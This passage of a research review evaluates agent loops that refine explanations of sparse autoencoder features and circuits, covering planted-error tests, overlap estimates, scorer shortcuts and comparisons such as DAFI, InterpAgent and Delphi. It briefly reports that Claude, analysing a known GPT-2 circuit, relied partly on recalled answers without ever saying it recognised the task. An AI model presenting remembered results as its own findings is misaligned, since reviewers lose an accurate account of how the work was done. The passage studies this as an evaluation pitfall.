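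This remedy requires no extra resources, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The nearest result is from Kumar and colleagues' work on news summaries, where judges who saw a correct reference summary next to the source article lost 82% of the precision that the article had added. Plausible extra material can evidently distract a judge even if it is true.

### Checks by people

Only people can check whether an explanation means the same thing to a human reader as it does to the models. Their time is scarce, and comparing the answers of two model readers already reveals disagreements but not shared errors. People should therefore spend much of their time on texts where the model readers agree.

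A method from Gorbett and colleagues finds some shared errors without human help by asking a model about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one. For explanations, the loop can ask a reader whether a text fits the explanation and, separately, whether it falls outside it. If two readers each say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The method misses errors that a reader makes consistently, and the readers that look most dependable usually make errors of this kind.

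Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to take claims that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. It scored 0.82 on familiar datasets (0.5 is guessing) but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. A new feature is more like a new dataset, so checking a random sample of the texts on which the models agree is safer than relying on the detector. The sample also gives an estimate of how common shared errors are.

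### Planting known errors

Whether any of these remedies works for a particular loop is something researchers can measure. One method, long familiar from software testing, is to plant errors and count how many the loop catches:

1. Take explanations that have held up on large fresh samples and in a check by a person.
2. Damage each one in a known way, for example by deleting a condition, adding a false one or dropping one of several alternatives.
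3. Measure the feature on a few texts to confirm that the damaged explanation really is wrong.
4. Give the damaged explanations to the loop, mixed with undamaged ones, and record which errors each finder catches.

The undamaged explanations show how often the loop reports a fault that isn't there. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because catching 40 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from about 67% to 89%.

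Results by kind of error are more informative than the total. Suppose two finders each catch nine in ten dropped grammatical forms but only two in ten dropped meanings, and the test contains equal numbers of both. Each finder misses 45% of the errors overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same error about 20% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's calculation gives (0.1² + 0.8²)/2 ≈ 33%, and the actual rate could be higher if difficulty also varies within each kind.

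The method's weakness is that someone has to invent the errors. If a language model invents them, it will tend to produce the kinds of errors that language models readily generate, so similar models will seem better at finding errors than they are. Real mistakes that language models missed and a person or a corpus search later caught are much better test material.

### Estimating what remains from the overlap

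The other method uses the counterexamples that two finders have already found. Suppose an explanation has *N* faults, of which one finder detects *n*<sub>1</sub>, the other *n*<sub>2</sub>, and both detect *m*. If the finders are independent, the second should detect the same share of the first one's finds as of all faults, so *m*/*n*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *n*<sub>2</sub>/*N*. Rearranging gives

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

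Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low when the finders are alike, and the error can be severe. Suppose two finders each overlook 20 of 100 faults. If their oversights are independent, they share 64 finds and the estimate is 80 × 80/64 = 100, which correctly includes the four faults that neither has found. If all the oversights fall on the same quarter of the faults, as in Eckhardt and Lee's calculation, they share 76 finds. The estimate is then about 84, the number they have found between them, so it leaves out the 16 faults that neither has found.

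Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same fault. Two finders will rarely describe a fault in the same words, so it is better to group counterexamples by the repair they require. Grouping too finely reduces the overlap between finders and inflates the estimate.

### A worked example

An invented variant of the EleutherAI "stop" feature has more triggers than the original. The loop has settled on the explanation "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", which misses 12 kinds of case. Two language models from different companies look for these cases, and a separate search covers corpus passages on which the feature fires.

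| Kind of miss | Model A | Model B | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can't stop" | found | found | found |
| "didn't stop" | found | found | found |
| "doesn't stop" | found | found | found |
| "wouldn't stop" | found | found | |
| "couldn't stop" | found | found | |
| "shouldn't stop" | found | | |
| "mustn't stop" | | found | |
| "a non-stop flight" | | | found |
| "STOP" in a telegram | | | found |
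| "pull out all the stops" | | | found |
| "a stop-loss order" | | | |
| "the oboe stop" on an organ | | | |

The two models find six kinds each and share five, so the estimate is 6 × 6/5 = 7.2. Together they have found seven, so a researcher who trusted the estimate would stop searching with five kinds undiscovered. Both models searched in the same sensible way, starting from "don't" and "won't" and trying other contractions.

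The corpus search also finds six kinds, three of which the models had found. If the two models are counted as one search that found seven kinds, the estimated total is 7 × 6/3 = 14. All three searches together have found ten, so the estimate is that about four remain, while the true number is two. Counts this small give only a rough idea, since one more shared find would have lowered the estimate to 10.5. Even so, the second estimate gives the researcher a reason to keep looking.

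The researcher could have had the same warning earlier by testing the models on planted errors. If the models had caught nearly all the missing contractions but hardly any missing meanings, the researcher would have known not to rely on them for a word with as many meanings as "stop".

The reader's judgments still need checking. A lenient reader might count "can't stop" as covered because it means much the same as "won't stop", and the corpus search would then report no miss. The researcher draws 30 passages where the feature fires and that the reader counted as covered, and reads them without seeing the reader's verdicts. Two of the 30 contain "can't stop", so the reader's error rate on such passages is about 7%, with a wide margin of error. A second model should reread the rest before the proposer revises anything.

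## Testing whether the loop improved the explanations

A loop can repair faults in an explanation and still be a poor use of money, because a one-shot method with the same budget could write dozens of explanations and keep the best. Several groups report that their loops beat one-shot explanation, and two found no gain. In most of the favourable comparisons, the loop had an advantage unrelated to counterexamples, such as more attempts or evaluation on a score already available to it during refinement.

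### The same budget for both sides

Luck alone can produce an apparent gain when a method keeps the highest-scoring of many explanations. NeuronScope picks from up to 40 candidates, while the baseline in Liu and colleagues' experiment is a single unrefined explanation, and the average gain was 0.08. The highest of 40 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If 40 equally good candidates had scores that varied by luck with a standard deviation of 0.037, picking the highest would therefore produce the whole gain:

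$$2.16 \times 0.037 \approx 0.08$$

Some of the variation between candidates' scores probably reflects real differences in quality, in which case picking the highest-scoring candidate helps. But a one-shot method can also write 40 candidates and pick the highest-scoring one.

A fair test therefore needs two baselines. Comparing the loop with a single one-shot explanation shows whether it beats what people use now. Comparing it with the best of many one-shot explanations, chosen with the same scorer, shows whether feedback from counterexamples helps beyond the benefit of extra attempts. This second baseline should use as many tokens as the loop. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured 727 tokens for a one-shot explanation and 16,867 for InterpAgent's four rounds, so the baseline would get 23 one-shot drafts, or somewhat fewer once the scoring is included.

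### A scorer and texts that the loop never saw

The final test also needs fresh texts, since a loop can fit its explanation to any text it has used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies one-shot descriptions, takes the examples for writing from one set of articles and the examples for testing from another, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, write descriptions and test each other's. Half of the features are a random sample, and the other half are those whose removal does the most damage to the model. The same design would suit a loop, as long as the testing model has given the loop no feedback. The two models can still share errors, so a person should check a sample.

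Even on fresh texts, a scorer can find the right answers without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested simple rules that ignore the explanation. In fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, activating passages had an average of 1.9 highlighted tokens and non-activating ones had 3.6, because the software chose the two numbers differently. A rule that compared each passage's count with the standard count for non-activating passages reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. When the rule had to infer the standard count from the highlights, it scored 0.902 on 500 new features, and the language models scored 0.844.

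Chen found a similar flaw in current Delphi, which always highlights position 24 in non-activating passages of 32 tokens. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a highlight there, so checking that position gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Simulation tests also have a shortcut, because the strongest activation falls on the middle token in 91.3% of Neuronpedia's stored activating passages. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

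Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about an explanation only if

$$\mathrm{score}(e) > S_{\mathrm{rule}} \ge \mathrm{score}(\tilde e)$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *ẽ* is an explanation of another feature, and *S*<sub>rule</sub> is the best score any such rule achieves on the same passages.

The comparison with another feature's explanation seems the more important of the two. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, randomly assigned explanations did little better than guessing. Their scorer was evidently using the explanations, even if a rule that ignored them could have scored higher. Chen likewise found no sign that the language models were counting highlights, and doesn't claim that published rankings of features are wrong. Researchers should repeat the random assignment after refinement, because many rounds of revision might produce wording that scores well for any feature.

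### Features with a known description

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real feature, so a low score could mean a bad explanation, a bad scorer or a feature with no short description. Artificial features remove that uncertainty. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions and asked language models to work out what each one did. The models could run a function on any input but couldn't see its code.

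About half of the functions were numeric and half worked on strings. The ones most like features used a language model, Vicuna-13B, to judge whether a word belonged to a topic such as plants, and returned the probability that Vicuna gave to "yes". This probability averaged 0.85 for words that people had listed under the topic and 0.08 for words from other topics. Sixty functions responded to either of two topics, like a polysemantic feature. Others had exceptions. One returned the capital of any country outside Asia, much as a "mathematics" feature might activate on everything in mathematics except algebra.

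The best agent tested by Schwettmann and colleagues chose its own inputs and revised its description as results came in. It did better than methods that used only prepared examples, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions captured the general behaviour but missed local details, which a search for counterexamples should find. The models date from 2023, so the 48% failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

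One of FIND's tests hardly penalised descriptions that were too broad, as with detection scoring that uses random silent passages. A language model read the description and picked the matching example out of three, where the two wrong ones came from other functions.

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the same idea to images with MAIA, an agent that studies the neurons of vision models. They built synthetic neurons that responded to one concept, to either of two, or to one only when another was also present. The last kind resembles a text feature that responds to *stop* only after *don't*.

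Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran a newer check on a small language model with very few non-zero weights, which makes its neurons easier to understand. Other researchers had already identified by hand four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. InterpAgent's search component found two of the four, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had given it separate sets of code with single and double quotes, so this tested its ability to find neurons more than to explain them. They then ran the explanation loop on neurons for 14 kinds of Python syntax, and the resulting explanations predicted activation on model-written tests with 75% accuracy. They didn't compare these explanations with descriptions written by hand.

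A better test would be easy to build for text features. A short program could fire on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the loop would treat the program's output as a feature's activation. Researchers could compare the explanation's predictions with the program's output on thousands of texts. Rules with exceptions, several meanings and random noise would make the test harder. A loop that fails on such rules is unlikely to do well on real features, although success wouldn't prove that it can explain real features well.

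### Gains on hard features

In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) gave agents features that are hard to interpret. The agents formed hypotheses, tested them on new texts and revised them based on the activations. Their explanations had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than those of existing methods. One feature that had puzzled the researchers turned out to fire on tokens that express a conceptual parallel. Maher and colleagues conclude that some features seem uninterpretable only because earlier methods allowed a single attempt at explaining them.

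Testing the loop on hard features makes sense because a perfect explanation can't be improved. But choosing features by their low one-shot scores would bias the comparison. Some features score low because their first explanation was unlucky, and a second one-shot attempt would do better on average. A fair test can use one set of explanations to choose the hard features and a new set of one-shot explanations as the baseline.

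### DAFI and SAGE

The largest recent gain comes from DAFI, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested it on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, and also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 25 features. The input score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature, and how often nearby texts written to fall outside the explanation don't activate it.

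| Method | Fitting texts that activate | Nearby texts that stay silent | Input score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI before refinement | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | |
| DAFI | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 13.3 million |

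DAFI scored 13.1 points more than SAGE while using slightly fewer tokens, including those used to explain the feature's outputs. DAFI already led by 3.8 points before it refined anything, and refinement added the other 9.3. The initial 3.8 points can't come from a better loop. They may come from DAFI's starting examples or prompts, or from the score itself, which Liu and colleagues designed and SAGE was not built to optimize.

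The 9.3 points are the better evidence for refinement, but they may be inflated by how DAFI selects explanations. It uses the input score from each round to revise the explanation, then returns the best round's explanation with its score from that round. The reported averages are consistent with a test of only five texts of each kind per feature, and a feature passes when at least four of the five are right for both kinds. An explanation that is right about 70% of the texts of each kind would pass one test 28% of the time. If the loop wrote new texts for each round but didn't improve the explanation, it would pass at least one of three tests 63% of the time. Keeping the best round also helps to explain why the weaker of the two rates fell for only one of 250 features.

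DAFI recomputes the firing threshold for each new explanation. A revision can therefore change which texts count as activating, and part of a higher score may come from the new threshold. Testing the first and last explanations on the same large set of new texts, with one fixed threshold, would show how much the explanations improved.

Liu and colleagues checked some of DAFI's judgements with other judges. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the original model on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about a feature's outputs and 80.4% of those about how inputs and outputs are connected. Two of the paper's authors, who couldn't see the scores, rated the claimed connections for 40 features. One agreed with DAFI's decisions on 95.0% of them and the other on 92.5%. They also rated the input explanations, but the published comparison covers only the connections, so neither check tests the 91.4% figure.

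### One explanation against four

InterpAgent's results look strong at first. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked a one-shot explanation together with up to four refinements. A refinement came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five explanations were interchangeable, one of the four refinements would come first 80% of the time. The full results show how often each explanation won:

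| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
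| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude and Gemini, the one-shot explanation won almost exactly one time in five, as expected if all five explanations were equally good. For Claude, the difference is two features out of 60. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot explanation won more often than any single refinement, and the first refinement did particularly badly. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. The Gemini rows slightly support this, but the other three rows don't.

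The refinements aren't independent, however, which changes the 80% figure. For one feature, all four describe informal French in discussions of technology, in slightly different words. If the four were so alike that they succeeded or failed together, the one-shot explanation should win half the time when neither side is better. Winning only 20% of the time would then be a clear sign that refinement helps. If the loop were useless, the refinements should therefore win between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on how similar they are.

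The ranking method has the opposite effect. InterpAgent ranks the explanations on seven measures and averages the ranks, so adding refinements can make the one-shot explanation lose even if it would beat each of them head to head. Suppose the one-shot explanation beats every refinement on four measures, loses to all of them on three, and the order among the refinements is random. Against any single refinement it would always win, with an average rank of 1.43 against 1.57. Against four refinements its average rank is 2.71, and more than half of the time at least one refinement has a lower, and therefore better, average.

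One problem with the seven measures is that they also guide the revisions they evaluate. Another is that InterpAgent's version of fuzzing can reward a wrong answer, because it highlights one or two random tokens and gives credit when the model labels them as the cause of the activation. In the French example, the third refinement ranked above the one-shot explanation even though the texts that should have activated the feature activated it less than the controls did.

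InterpAgent's experiment therefore doesn't show whether the loop improved the explanations. A direct comparison of the one-shot explanation and the last refinement on new texts would be much easier to interpret.

### An agent that did no better than Delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to fix the failures they had found in Delphi's explanations. It could look at weaker activations, write texts to break its own hypothesis, compare matched pairs of texts, and amplify the feature to see its effect on the model's output. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automatic explanations. Human interpretability researchers wrote a third set, using Neuronpedia to test texts and amplify features. These are the average scores on 27 features:

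| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent and Delphi each scored higher on 13 features, and their scores correlated at 0.81. The agent sometimes found a better explanation in runs chosen because Delphi had failed, but these successes didn't raise the average. For example, Delphi had explained one feature as the preposition "on", and the agent correctly identified it as nouns related to television.

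Some of the reasons lie in the agent. It kept working on bad hypotheses when it should have started over. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then wrote 45 rephrasings without further tests, for a 2% gain. In several runs, it reached a correct explanation and then made it worse. Runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and early findings got lost in the growing text. The agent consistently did better when it had a tool for saving findings and reread them before its final answer.

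A simple script did better than both Delphi and the agent, even though the agent's loop had far more tools. The script tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the one with the highest score, which is close to the best-of-many baseline that most other studies lack. Its advantage may come partly from lucky scores, but that applies to any loop that picks its answer by score.

### A limit in the features or in the scorer

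Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two interpretations of the null result. One is that the features themselves limit the scores. If a feature fires on a messy collection of texts, no short explanation can predict it well, so all methods will score similarly. The other is that precise explanations get lower scores because the scorer is a language model, and a long list of conditions is hard for it to apply.

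Some evidence supports the ceiling. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the features by how much of their total activation came from a single token. The best of the three explanations scored 91.6% on average for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five least concentrated. However, the same model scored all of these explanations, so the lower average could also mean that the model handles complicated patterns badly.

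The human experts' low scores are weak evidence for a ceiling, since a ceiling should limit everyone to about the same score, and the experts scored 14 points below the agent on the same features. Delphi had not reached the ceiling either, since taking the best of the three explanations for each feature gives an average of 85.5%, compared with Delphi's 83.8%.

Results on individual features give clearer evidence that the scorer is the problem. Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The feature can't explain the low score, because the shorter explanation scored almost perfectly. On another feature, the human explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had proved accurate in manual testing. A messy feature can lower a score towards 50%, but it shouldn't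 lower the score that far below 50%.

Even with a perfect reader, the more precise explanation would score only slightly higher. Suppose "so far" accounts for 95% of the activating passages, and "thus far" and "to date" account for the rest. On a balanced test, the short explanation, which covers only "so far", would score 97.5%, and the full explanation would score 100%. A few misreadings of the full explanation would be enough to cancel that difference.

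Parkhamchuk and Payne had also asked the experts to explain a feature's effect on the output, which detection ignores. For one feature, an expert's explanation that it anticipates a next word related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne judge that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind, and that all the automatic methods explain them wrongly. The agent could have tested for such effects but rarely did, because the score didn't reward it.

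The scorer therefore accounts for much of the gap between the experts and the automatic methods. This doesn't show that the agent's explanations were better than Delphi's, since the agent had adapted to the same scorer and used a similar style. Tests on artificial features would show whether the scorer or the explanations limit the scores, because these features are built so that a correct explanation should score 100%. If correct explanations still scored around 80%, the scorer would be the cause.

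### Agents that explain circuits

The other null result comes from a related problem, describing the components of circuits. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together perform a task. Many of them are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what each component does in six circuits that other researchers had already analysed. The agent designed its own experiments, making an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. A one-shot version instead received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment. GPT-5, acting as judge, then matched each description to one of the published ones.

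The agent had no consistent advantage across the six tasks, even though it used more computation. Haklay and colleagues argue that a comparison of final answers alone leaves out the agent's better research process, such as the new prompts it wrote to test whether a hypothesis held more generally. A record of that process is useful to anyone checking the work. But a better process should lead to better answers at least sometimes, and there was no reliable improvement in this test.

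The published descriptions were an unreliable standard, because an agent loses points for correcting a wrong one. For example, earlier work had labelled one head of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Claude could also recall some of the answers. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked directly about the circuit for this task, Claude listed its attention heads and their functions without any experiments. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its descriptions mostly used different terms from the original paper's, so the problem would have been easy to overlook.

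To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so Claude was evidently using the experiments at least in part. It may have performed well at lower noise levels because it relied on memory or because a pattern was still visible in the data.

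Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no published answer. Swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should hardly change the model's predictions, and a good analysis should group such heads together. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average was higher than the one-shot version's on two tasks and lower on three. The result is mixed again, even though memory and the experts' mistakes affect this measure much less.

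The memory problem also affects tests on features, but to a lesser degree. Neuronpedia's explanations are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Training a new sparse autoencoder for the test would avoid this, because nobody would have described its features yet.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what the refined explanation had to beat and in who set the exam:

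| System | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | one one-shot explanation | model-written texts, similar to its own tests; correlation on held-out passages | large gain; small gain |
| NeuronScope | the same explanation before refinement | correlation, also used to choose the winner | gain of 0.08 |
| Multi-Shot AutoInterp | existing methods, on hard features | prediction accuracy | gain of 7.7% |
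| DAFI | SAGE, and its own first draft | model-written texts, also used to guide revision | gains of 13.1 and 9.3 points |
| InterpAgent | one one-shot explanation against four refinements | seven measures, also used to guide revision | unclear |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Delphi | detection, fuzzing and embedding, which the agent could check as it worked | no gain |
| Circuit agent | one-shot analysis of fixed experiments | agreement with published descriptions | no consistent gain |

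It is fairly clear that loops gain a lot when the score measures whether texts a model writes from the explanation activate the feature. SAGE and DAFI run this same test in every round. When the score uses corpus passages, SAGE's gain shrinks to 0.07, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent shows no gain.

The large gains still have some value, because an explanation is more useful if a model can write activating texts from it, and one-shot explanations often fail this test badly. A loop could also fix many overly broad explanations without raising their detection scores, since random passages where the feature is inactive barely test for that fault.

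Practice on the test can't be the full explanation, because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could also check its detection and fuzzing scores and still didn't beat Delphi. The choice of features might matter, since *Multi-shot AutoInterp* covered only hard ones, but the agent also trailed Delphi on Parkhamchuk and Payne's five least concentrated features, 74.2% to 76.2%. A stronger model might help, since Haiku 4.5 is one of the smaller ones, but the circuit agent used a much larger Claude model and showed no consistent gains.

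No published comparison for features combines a best-of-many baseline with new texts and a scorer the loop hasn't used. Until one does, the favourable results support only the claim that loops produce explanations whose predicted texts activate the feature more reliably. They don't show that the counterexamples caused the gain, because more attempts and selection by score could account for part or all of it.

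### The cost of using a loop and of testing one

Parkhamchuk and Payne studied a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features in a single layer. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, running their agent on all of them would cost about $6,400 to $28,000. With a small model, GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent cost $0.0061 per feature, or about $100 for a layer of that size, but refinement did worst with that model. A one-shot explanation from the same model cost $0.0002, or about $3 for the layer. DAFI used 0.76 million tokens per feature, which would come to more than 12 billion for a layer of that size.

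A cheaper plan is to write one-shot explanations for every feature and send only the bad ones to the loop. If nine in 50 explanations need the loop, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's manual check, it would run on about 2,950 features for the whole layer and cost $1,150 to $5,000. The saving depends on having a cheap test for bad explanations, such as scoring each explanation on close negatives and on passages with weak activations.

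Testing whether a loop works costs much less than running it on every feature. Suppose the loop's explanation is better than the baseline's for 60% of features. A standard statistical test would detect this only about one time in ten with 27 features, but nearly four times in five with 200. Even at $1.70 per feature, running the loop on 200 features would cost $340. Adding the best-of-many baseline might double that. Human checks of the passages would probably be the largest expense.
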